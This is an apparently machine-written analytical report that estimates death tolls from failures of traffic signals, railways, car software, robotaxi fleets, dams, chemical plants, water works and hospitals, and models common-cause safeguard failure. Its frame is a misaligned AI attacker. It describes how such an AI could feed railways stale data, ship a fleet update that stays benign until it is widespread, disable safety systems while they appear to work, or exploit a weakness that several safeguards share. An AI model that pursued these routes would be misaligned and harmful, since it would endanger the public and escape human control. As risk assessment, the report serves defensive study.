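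## What happens on roads and railways when signals or vehicle software fail?

Cars and trains can usually stop when something goes wrong, and engineers have designed traffic lights and railway signals around that fact. An attack that disabled every traffic light in the United States would probably kill between 50 and a few hundred people a day, many of them because ambulances arrived late. Software inside vehicles is more dangerous because one update can reach a million cars, some of which will be moving fast when a fault occurs. A simultaneous fault in a million cars might kill about 500 people, and a fault in many more cars could kill thousands.

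### Why crossing traffic rarely gets two green lights

A computer in a roadside cabinet, called a controller, runs the lights at each junction. In some areas, staff at a traffic management centre can send it a different timing plan, so an AI with access to the centre could make queues much longer. It would be much harder for the AI to give green lights to crossing streams of traffic at the same time, because a separate device in the cabinet, called a conflict monitor, checks what the controller does. If the monitor detects an unsafe combination of lights, it overrides the controller, according to a guide by MARC (2023), the planning agency for the Kansas City region. The lights then flash until a technician repairs the junction. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, says the lights should flash red in every direction, so all drivers have to stop before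 they cross.

The monitor works well against an outsider because it still works when the timing plan is wrong. But it checks only the electrical signals that reach the lamps. Jefferson County, an American local authority, tells residents that strong winds or a collision can turn a traffic light to face the wrong drivers, and the monitor would not detect this. It also cannot keep the lights on in a power cut.

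### Do more people crash at dark junctions?

Drivers are supposed to treat a dark or flashing-red junction as a four-way stop. *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, by Harding, Tarr and colleagues, compared daily crashes in all 58 Californian counties over 77 days in autumn 2019, when utilities repeatedly cut the power to avoid starting wildfires. After allowing for weather, holidays and the day of the week, crashes were 7 percent lower (range 2 to 12 percent) on the days with the most customers without power than on days without shutoffs, though the researchers had expected an increase. Drivers may have been more careful. The paper cites a 2015 power cut in the Netherlands, when sensors recorded a 40 percent fall in traffic speed.

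An attack would probably do more harm than this result suggests. The utilities had warned their customers, so many people may have stayed at home. The decrease was no longer statistically significant when measured in crashes per mile driven on freeways instead of per resident. Some junctions also have backup batteries, which often last four to eight hours. County-wide figures can easily hide an increase at a few dozen dark junctions.

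Houston fared worse after Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than two million people there in July 2024. In *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl*, Zhang analysed the state's crash records for the following week. Crashes at traffic lights rose from about 62 a day to 104, and the number of people injured in them rose from 34 a day to 48. In Austin, an ice storm in early 2023 affected about 40 percent of the signals and left 118 completely dark at the peak, according to Austin Monitor (2023). Crashes there rose threefold from the previous year. Icy roads explain part of that increase, but Austin Monitor reports that collisions continued to spike well after the thaw.

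Crashes at dark signals are rare over a whole year, but they tend to be serious. Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems*, found 310 of them in New York State police reports for 2003 to 2007. In 77.7 percent, one vehicle hit another at a right angle, and the side of a car gives its occupants little protection. More than two thirds of the 310 crashes injured somebody. ABC13's *Passenger killed in crash at intersection with blacked-out stoplight from power outage* describes a fatal crash in Houston to which police thought the dark signal and poor visibility could both have contributed. In Ohio, reviewers found only 17 crashes possibly caused by a dark signal among more than 26,000 at junctions with lights. Because signals are seldom dark, such low totals reveal little about the risk at a junction during an outage.

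Flashing signals also seem to be more dangerous than normal ones. *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections* (2013) summarises studies of junctions where the signals used to flash late at night to save energy. In two studies that corrected for the choice of unusually dangerous junctions, returning to normal signals cut night-time crashes by 27 and 35 percent. Those signals flashed yellow for the main road, so its drivers did not have to stop. Signals that flash red in all directions would probably increase crashes by less.

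In Houston, about 14 more people a day were injured, or seven per million people without power. If all 340 million Americans faced the same increase, about 2,400 more people would be injured each day. American roads have roughly one death for every 60 injuries, so about 40 more people would die each day, on top of the usual 100 or so. This rough estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the storm caused some of the Houston crashes in ways other than cutting the power, and people would drive less after the first day. In a general blackout, the count of excess deaths would already include these deaths.

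### Trains stop when information is lost

Railway signalling is designed to stop trains when information is missing. In the traditional system, a weak electric current runs through the rails of each section of track, and the signal can show green only while the current reaches a detector at the other end. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the signal behind it turns red. A broken rail, a cut cable or a dead battery also turns the signal red. Most faults therefore stop trains that could safely have continued.

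An interlocking also prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, even if they try to. On many main lines, equipment on the train applies the brakes if the driver goes past the point where the train's permission to travel ends. Some of these systems also brake when radio messages stop arriving.

An attacker can exploit this caution to cause delays. In August 2023 somebody broadcast false emergency-stop calls in north-western Poland, which halted about 20 trains but hurt nobody. Stopped trains can become dangerous in tunnels or hot weather, although rescuers usually have hours to reach them. The Iberian blackout stranded about 35,000 passengers on trains and underground lines.

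The protection fails if old information looks current. On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment on a high-speed line near Wenzhou, in eastern China. Because of a design flaw, the equipment kept sending the last reading from before the fault, which showed an empty track. But a train had stopped there because the lightning had also disrupted the signals it relied on. It had just started moving again when a second train, running on a green signal, hit it from behind at about 100 kilometres an hour. Four carriages fell from a viaduct. The accident killed 40 people and injured 172. Government investigators blamed the flawed equipment, the railway ministry's careless approval of it and the staff's poor response to the lightning damage.

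A misaligned AI that wanted to cause a rail crash would have to give the signalling system false information in a similar way. The two trains at Wenzhou carried about 1,630 people, and about 40 of them died, so killing 1,000 people would take about 25 such collisions. The AI would have to arrange them almost simultaneously, because railway controllers would stop traffic after the first few.

### One update can reach a whole fleet

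Roads have no controllers who can halt all the traffic, and cars increasingly share software. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over some functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired journalist was driving it, and made it lose power on a busy motorway near St Louis. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of Wired's article. The company said it knew of no injuries, and it sent owners the repaired software on a USB stick.

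Carmakers can now repair many faults over the air. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them new software. The same connection could deliver a malicious update, but an AI would first have to get the manufacturer to approve its code and sign it as genuine. Companies also tend to release updates in batches, so the code would have to behave normally until it had reached most of the fleet.

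Regulators have responded to both dangers. United Nations Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires them to protect updates against tampering, track the software in each vehicle and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe condition. The European Union has applied both to new models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. China's mandatory standards began to cover new models in January 2026. The United States has relied on voluntary guidance, although its safety regulator can order a recall when it finds a defect. The UN rules mostly govern how companies organise their work, so they make a planted flaw less likely but don't show that any particular car is secure.

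If a car's electronics fail, the driver can usually still stop it, though with more effort. In most cars the brake pedal and steering wheel still have a hydraulic or mechanical connection to the wheels, but a few recent models have no mechanical connection for steering.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches could turn off the engine, power steering and airbags in a moving car. The company recalled 2.6 million cars for this fault in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths over about a decade. Losing the engine therefore seems to kill fairly rarely. A car that accelerated by itself or could not brake would be far more dangerous.

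### How many people could a fleet-wide fault kill?

If every affected car loses control at the same moment, the estimate is:

deaths = vehicles affected × share moving at speed × chance that a loss of control is fatal

With 1 million vehicles, 5 percent of them moving at speed and a 1 percent chance of a death in each of those, 500 people would die. These inputs are assumptions. Cars are parked about 95 percent of the time, so 5 percent is a reasonable average for the share on the road and slightly high for the share moving fast.

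The data that Harding and colleagues used provides a check on the last input. California recorded 104,627 crashes over the 77 days it covers, or about 1,360 a day. About ten people a day died on the state's roads in 2018, which is roughly one death for every 135 recorded crashes, or 0.7 percent. The true share is lower because many minor crashes are never recorded, but a crash at motorway speed without brakes is much deadlier than an average one.

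The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles affected | 10,000 | 5 | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Share moving at speed | 1% (at night) | 100 | 10% (rush hour) | 1,000 |
| Chance of death | 0.1% (engine cuts out) | 50 | 5% (no brakes at high speed) | 2,500 |

The number of vehicles affected matters most because it could plausibly vary by a factor of a thousand or more. Traffic patterns limit the share moving at speed, and seat belts, airbags and crash barriers limit the chance of death. Manufacturers can also control the number of vehicles more directly than the other two factors, by updating a few thousand cars first and waiting to see what happens before updating the rest.

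With all three inputs at their high values, the formula gives 50,000 deaths. The flaw would have to be seven times as widespread as Fiat Chrysler's and disable the brakes of every affected car in the same minute of rush hour. Nothing like this has happened, and it is unlikely because different models have separate brake designs. But the formula alone does not rule it out, so confidence in a low toll depends on how well manufacturers keep their fleets from sharing a flaw.

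The timing could also raise the toll. If the fault struck each car the next time it reached a certain speed, it might affect more than half the fleet within a day, instead of only the 5 percent moving fast at one moment. In a fleet of a million cars, it could then kill over 5,000 people if nobody changed their plans. But news of hundreds of crashes would spread within an hour or two, and many people would stop driving. No authority can issue a ground stop for cars, but a warning sent to every phone would have some of the same effect.

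Road crashes kill about 3,200 people a day worldwide, so 500 deaths would be less than a sixth of the daily toll, and 5,000 would be less than two days' worth. In the United States, 500 deaths is about five days' worth of road deaths.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco's blackout

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a fault, but the fleets are still small. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. If half of those cars had been moving at speed and lost control, 20 people would have died at the 1 percent rate. The article also reports that California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways in November 2026 after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then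 took them off freeways in every state, keeping them off the roads where a loss of control would be most dangerous.

Driverless cars usually deal with problems by stopping, which can block the road. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars then stood in the road waiting for an answer.

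The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo taxis stopped 1,593 times in the affected area. Just over 800 of them entered it, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, some stopped taxis blocked others, which makes a jam harder to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand.

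The driving software had mostly worked. Koopman, an expert, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they need less help.

A fault in a company's own systems can stop its driverless taxis without a blackout. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis. China then suspended new licences for driverless cars, according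 to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). An AI that sent a stop command to a whole fleet could probably cause a similar jam, and a much larger one if these fleets grow to hundreds of thousands of cars.

### What blocked ambulances would add

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services in San Francisco, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo later told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout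 timeline* (2026). Neither SFCTA nor The Voice of San Francisco reports a death from these delays.

Delays of a few minutes can kill when they affect many patients. Anupam Jena and colleagues studied American cities on the days of large marathons, which close many roads (New England Journal of Medicine, 2017). Ambulances took about four minutes longer than usual to reach hospital. Among older patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest, 28.2 percent died within 30 days on marathon days, compared with 24.9 percent on other days.

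Americans have a little over 1.1 million heart attacks and cardiac arrests a year, or about 3,200 a day. If roads everywhere were as blocked as they are on a marathon day, and patients of all ages had the same increase in mortality, about 100 more people would die for each day of jams. That is more than twice the estimate for crashes at dark junctions. Strokes, serious injuries, fires and delays closer to 40 minutes than to four would add to the toll. But the jams would not cover every road or last all day, particularly once people started staying at home.

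Companies can reduce this harm by taking their cars off the road early. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its San Francisco service before a series of storms arrived, partly to keep routes clear for emergency crews, the Los Angeles Times reported. Waymo had several days' notice from the weather forecast, which it would not have before an attack.

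## What could failures at dams, chemical plants, water works and hospitals do?

One failure at a large dam or chemical plant can kill thousands of people, because these sites hold large amounts of water or dangerous chemicals close to homes. But neglect, poor design and bad weather contributed far more to the worst of these disasters than control systems did. There are perhaps a few dozen sites worldwide where an AI acting through software alone could kill more than 1,000 people, though that number is little better than a guess. Attackers have reached water works and hospitals much more often than dams and chemical plants, but a failure at any one water works or hospital kills few people.

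### Four of the worst accidents

| Accident | Early deaths | Later deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, China, 1975 | about 26,000 drowned (official count) | about 145,000 from disease and hunger, though some totals reach 230,000 |
| Bhopal gas release, India, 1984 | 2,300 to 10,000 | totals of up to 25,000 |
| Chernobyl reactor, Soviet Union, 1986 | about 30 | 4,000 to 16,000 projected cancer deaths, with some estimates much higher |
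| Fukushima reactors, Japan, 2011 | none from radiation | about 2,300 linked to the evacuation |

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal. The water reacted with the liquid and heated it until it boiled off as a gas, which drifted over nearby neighbourhoods. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water, while other investigators blamed careless pipe-washing. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration months earlier. A scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was on standby, and a flare that should have burned it was out of service for repairs. The plant had little automation, so software could have influenced almost nothing that night. At a modern plant, an AI might be able to stop the cooling and hide the rising temperature, but it would not control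 how much poison the company stores or how close people live to the plant.

The Banqiao dam collapsed in August 1975, after a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain on parts of Henan province in three days. The flood was larger than the dam's engineers had planned for. Silt had partly blocked the gates, telephone lines were down, and dozens of other dams in the area failed too. The hydrologist Chen Xing had earlier argued for more gates on the region's dams but was overruled. Control software could have affected when the gates opened and whether people downstream got a warning, but not how much rain fell.

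At Chernobyl, operators had disabled several protections to run a test. The reactor's design also contributed to the accident, because its power rose when its cooling water boiled away, and the control rods at first raised the power further as they went in. An AI at the controls could have made the same mistakes, but most other reactors lose power when they lose cooling water.

The Fukushima reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but a tsunami then flooded their backup generators. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, about 7 percent of full power at first and half a percent after a day, so it melts without pumps to cool it. A very long blackout could also cause a meltdown if the generators failed or ran out of fuel. Many plants now keep portable pumps and generators for this reason.

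### Has a control fault ever broken a dam?

In December 2005, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overflowed. Its water-level sensors had come loose and read too low, so the pumps kept filling it. The backup sensors that should have stopped the pumps were mounted too high for the water to reach them in time. The overflow broke open the embankment, and about five million cubic metres of water ran down the mountain in less than half an hour. It swept away a park superintendent's family, who all survived. The campground below was almost empty, though it would have been busy in summer.

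Taum Sauk is the clearest evidence that false data alone can destroy a dam. The reservoir was unusual, though, because pumps filled it and it had no spillway to carry off excess water. Most dams hold back a river, so to destroy one, an AI would have to keep the gates shut during a flood and stop anyone from opening them by hand.

Opening a dam's gates is easier than breaking the dam. In June 2014 operators at the Larji dam in northern India released water without adequate warning, and 24 engineering students standing in the riverbed drowned. Power station equipment can also kill. At Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya plant in 2009, a turbine broke loose and water flooded the machine hall, killing 75 people. Grid controllers had repeatedly changed the turbine's output that night, which added to the vibration, but its bolts had been wearing out for years.

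The toll from a dam break depends mostly on warning time. In 1988 Curtis Brown and Wayne Graham of the US Bureau of Reclamation estimated from past floods that about half of the people at risk die if they have less than 15 minutes' warning, and about one in 5,000 if they have more than 90. At those rates, 1,000 deaths would mean about 2,000 people at risk with the shorter warning, or five million with the longer one. The rule is rough, and living far from the dam doesn't guarantee a warning. At Banqiao, people many hours downstream never heard that the water was coming. An AI that could also delay the warning would do more harm than one that only broke the dam.

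### Protection that works without the main controls

Besides its ordinary controls, a chemical plant commonly has a safety instrumented system to shut down a process that becomes dangerous. The system often has three copies of each sensor and acts when two of them agree. For very dangerous processes, engineers typically require the system to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. That figure accounts for worn parts and similar faults, but not for an intruder who changes the system's logic.

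Mechanical safety devices have no software that an AI could change. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes the spring, and a rupture disc is a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure. A wall around a tank contains a spill whatever the control room screens show. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in when the current stops.

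Engineers size a relief valve for the accidents they expect, and a faster reaction can overwhelm it. In 2007 the cooling failed on a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida, the relief device was too small for the reaction, and the explosion killed four people. A relief valve also protects the vessel, but not necessarily the people nearby. At Bhopal the relief valve opened as intended, and gas escaped through it untreated because no treatment equipment beyond the valve was working.

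Independent safety devices can also be broken before an accident begins. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a stuck gauge showed that a petrol tank still had room, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The overflowing petrol exploded, injuring 43 people. Nobody died, probably because it happened at six o'clock on a Sunday morning. An AI could fake a gauge reading fairly easily, but it would need luck or inside knowledge to find a site where the switch was also broken.

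### The 2017 intrusion in Saudi Arabia

In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was the first publicly known attack on equipment whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. The system detected a fault and shut the plant down, which eventually led staff to discover the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. The US government later imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute for its part in the attack.

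Investigators never established what the intruders meant to do next. The usual explanation is that they triggered the shutdown by mistake. If so, the fail-safe design worked, but a more careful attacker might have disabled the safety system while it still appeared to work. To cause an explosion, the attacker would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state through the ordinary controls, and the relief valves would still have been in place.

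In January 2003 a computer worm spread into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and operators had older instruments that still worked.

### Why it is hard to poison a city through its water works

A water works that supplies a million people might treat 400 million litres a day. Mixing one tonne of a chemical evenly into that much water raises the chemical's concentration by only 2.5 milligrams per litre. An AI could add only the chemicals already on site, no faster than the dosing pumps can deliver them. Many of these chemicals have a strong taste or smell at harmful doses.

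Instruments at water works measure chlorine and acidity continuously, and alarms sound when the readings leave their normal range. An AI in control of the computers could falsify the readings, but staff also test samples by hand. Treated water usually spends hours or days in tanks and pipes before it reaches a tap, which gives staff time to stop it and warn the public.

Small places have less protection. In 1992 a faulty system in Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska, put too much fluoride into the water, which killed one person and made nearly 300 ill. Failing to disinfect water is probably more dangerous than adding too much of a chemical to it. In Walkerton, Canada, seven people died in 2000 after bacteria from manure got into a well. The operators had neglected chlorination and falsified their records. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite passed through the filters and made about 400,000 people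 ill, of whom between 50 and 100 died. Killing 1,000 people this way would take at least ten outbreaks as deadly as Milwaukee's, and the illnesses would alert doctors well before then.

### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

A cyberattack on Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026 (FOX 9, *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack*) tested some of these protections. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, counted 36 affected systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). State officials said a system counted as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology (Casey, 2026, *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota*), so many of the 36 may have had no interruption.

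In one of the more serious cases, the attackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours, and staff restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). In the meantime, residents drew on the water tower, which usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attackers reached equipment at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, but the water supply continued as normal.

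The wider campaign did more damage in Georgia, where a cyberattack lowered the water pressure in Clayton County. The utility told people to boil their water, because dirty groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure falls. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that a boil-water advisory affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Some facilities elsewhere had flooding, but officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

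Nikita Shah's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, published by CSIS, reports that the campaign reached 12 or more states and 100 municipalities. Shah credits manual controls and backup water with preventing floods and contamination. American intelligence agencies suspected Iran, though the government had not confirmed this, and Shah thinks the aim was to frighten people. The low toll is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an attacker wanted to kill. Some attackers have gone further. Shah lists an attempt in Israel in April 2020 to poison the water by raising its chlorine level.

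The campaign also complicates the argument, made about power grids, that attacking dozens of sites at once takes a lot of coordination, because somebody reached dozens of water systems within two days. But turning equipment off in many towns is easier than causing a specific dangerous fault in each. The towns could also operate their equipment manually. By early August, Braham's two public works employees were running the plant by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). A small town may find that hard to sustain for months.

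### Do patients die when hospitals lose their computers?

Even with the power on, a hospital depends on software for test results, scans, drug doses and patient records. Ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, has disabled this software at hundreds of hospitals, so hospitals provide better evidence about deaths from cyberattacks than any other kind of site in this comparison.

The main study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), uses records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mostly covers people over 65, to measure the effects of ransomware attacks on hospitals. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already admitted when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal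 Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

An earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains the method in detail. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. Sicker patients stay longer, so they are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals without an attack and subtracted the difference they found there.

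The manuscript's results depend on which hospitals are used for comparison. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, the death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, a result that would have a 7 percent probability of arising by chance if attacks had no effect. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points. The increase was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, as one would expect if the attacks were the cause.

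The main reason to be careful with this result is that the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients may have died a little earlier than they otherwise would have, or the 30-day figures may be too noisy to show the effect.

The attacks killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one death for every two hospitals, if the published study covers about the same 163 hospitals. The true total is higher, because the estimate leaves out patients without Medicare.

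Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care, most of them descriptive. In one study they cite, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent at hospitals near an attacked one. The lower figure may be based on very few patients, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5 percent. Attacks do make neighbouring hospitals busier. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). But McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across their whole sample.

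Evidence from Britain is mixed too. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 National Health Service hospitals in May 2017, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored about 7 points higher on a mortality index that year (range 3 to 11). If 100 on that index means the expected number of deaths, as it usually does, a single week of disruption could explain the difference only if deaths that week were almost five times normal. More likely, the affected hospitals already differed from the others. In a 2019 study, Saira Ghafur and colleagues compared the week of the attack with ordinary weeks and found fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no difference in mortality.

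Deaths that investigators can trace to an attack are rare. Straw and colleagues mention one confirmed death and 170 cases of harm after a 2024 attack on a British laboratory company. In Germany, prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to another city during a 2020 attack, but could not show that the delay killed her.

An attack on every hospital at once would be much worse. About half a million people are in American hospitals on an ordinary day. If their death rate rose by 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points, between 3,900 and 6,000 more of them would die. This estimate may be too high, because it is based on Medicare patients, who are older and sicker than most, and some of their deaths may have come only slightly early. It may also be too low, because it leaves out patients who arrive after the attack, and no unaffected hospital would be nearby to take them. Nobody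 has attacked a whole country's hospitals this way, but hospitals share software, so a single fault can disrupt many of them. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, researchers at the University of California San Diego detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

### How many sites could kill a thousand people?

Chemical plants and dams are more likely than the other facilities considered here to cause 1,000 deaths within weeks. A single water works or hospital is very unlikely to do so. A reactor accident could cause that many deaths, but mostly through cancers decades later or the strain of a long evacuation.

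At Bhopal the gas reached about 500,000 people. The state government eventually attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, or 0.8 percent of those exposed. An early toll of 10,000 would put the death rate at 2 percent. At those rates, a cloud would have to reach between 50,000 and 130,000 people to cause 1,000 deaths. A cloud drifts downwind, so it covers only part of the area around a plant. If it covers a tenth, between 500,000 and 1.3 million people would have to live within range.

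In 2003 the GAO reported that 123 American chemical facilities had more than a million people within range of a worst-case release. The number has probably changed since then, partly because many water works have replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach. The worst case assumes that the largest tank empties within ten minutes, which normally happens only if the tank bursts. Software can open valves and overheat or overfill a vessel, but relief devices and walls would often keep the release smaller. If one in ten of these plants (a guess) could have a worst-case release through software alone, that would be about a dozen in the United States and perhaps a few dozen worldwide.

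Many more dams have at least 2,000 people living just below them. But in dry weather, software could break very few of these, mainly those with reservoirs that pumps can overfill, as happened at Taum Sauk. It could break more during an extreme flood, when keeping the gates shut could be enough, but crews would be watching the water closely and could often open the gates by hand.

The total could easily be ten times too high or too low. Plant owners' hazard studies would allow a much better estimate, but owners and governments keep many details confidential, partly so that attackers cannot use them.

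## Does large-scale harm require many safeguards to fail at once?

Killing millions of people within weeks would almost certainly require many separate failures. Killing a few thousand would not, since one very large blackout or one release from a badly placed chemical plant could be enough. People who doubt that an AI could cause mass death through infrastructure often argue that so many failures are unlikely to happen together. They are right if the attacker has only an even chance of succeeding at each step, but probably wrong if it succeeds nine times in ten or finds a weakness that many safeguards share.

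The argument runs as follows:

- Each dangerous system has several safeguards, and people die only if all of them fail.
- To kill millions of people, many such systems have to fail at about the same time and stay failed.
- Safeguards rarely fail, so the chance that this many fail together is negligible.

Most of this argument is sound, but it multiplies small probabilities, which gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, and they often aren't. Relief valves, conflict monitors and collision warnings do work separately from the main controls, and no single failure comes close to causing a million deaths. A week without power for 100 million people would probably kill between 5,000 and 20,000, and perhaps a few dozen plants and dams could each kill 1,000 people through software alone.

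### Swiss cheese and normal accidents

The best-known account of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who compared them in the 1990s to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes that operators make just before the accident. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor maintenance or bad design, which can go unnoticed for years.

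One bad decision can weaken several safeguards, so the need for them all to fail at once is less reassuring than people often suggest. At Bhopal, three safeguards were out of use on the same night. If each had been unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would have been unavailable together one millionth of the time. But the plant was losing money, and its managers had cut spending on safety and maintenance generally, which made simultaneous outages more likely.

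The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents that nobody foresaw. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in unexpected ways. They are also tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A new safeguard adds parts and connections, which can create new ways to fail. The Iberian blackout fits this description closely, since relays that protected individual plants sped up the collapse of the whole grid.

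Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not predict how often such accidents should happen. Flying is complex and leaves little time to correct mistakes, yet fatal accidents are very rare. Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers in the 1980s concluded that constant training and a habit of reporting small errors can keep even these systems safe. But they did not dispute that safeguards can fail together, and that risk depends more on whether the safeguards share a weakness than on how many there are.

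### Four safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time

Suppose four safeguards protect a tank, and each fails on 1 percent of the occasions when it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables all four, such as a flood or a faulty update. This is a *common-cause failure*, and its chance is:

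0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000

The shared cause makes a joint failure 50,000 times more likely. Adding a fifth safeguard exposed to the same cause would leave the chance that all the safeguards fail together at 1 in 2,000, but halving the share of failures due to that cause would reduce it to 1 in 4,000. Engineers typically assume that 1 to 10 percent of failures in duplicated equipment have a shared cause, which would put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

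Accidents have shown that a single cause can disable both a system and its backup. The tsunami at Fukushima flooded generators that were supposed to back each other up, and the router behind the November 2026 ground stop disrupted both primary and backup lines. An attacker would look for such shared weaknesses, so percentages that engineers take from accidental faults understate the chance that safeguards would fail together in an attack. If one account can change the settings of all four safeguards, an attacker who controls that account doesn't have to defeat each one separately.

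Different kinds of protection help much more than extra copies of the same kind. A spring-loaded relief valve or a wall around a tank has almost nothing in common with control software, so either one may protect better than several more layers of code.

### Forty successes out of fifty

For an attack on many sites, a better model is a series of attempts. Suppose an AI has to succeed at 40 out of 50 separate actions, for example disabling 40 of 50 substations. Van der Merwe's finding that the main obstacle to a $100 billion blackout is coordination across dozens to hundreds of targets describes a problem of roughly this kind. If the attempts are independent, the result depends heavily on how often each one works:

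| Chance that each action succeeds | Chance of at least 40 successes in 50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% |

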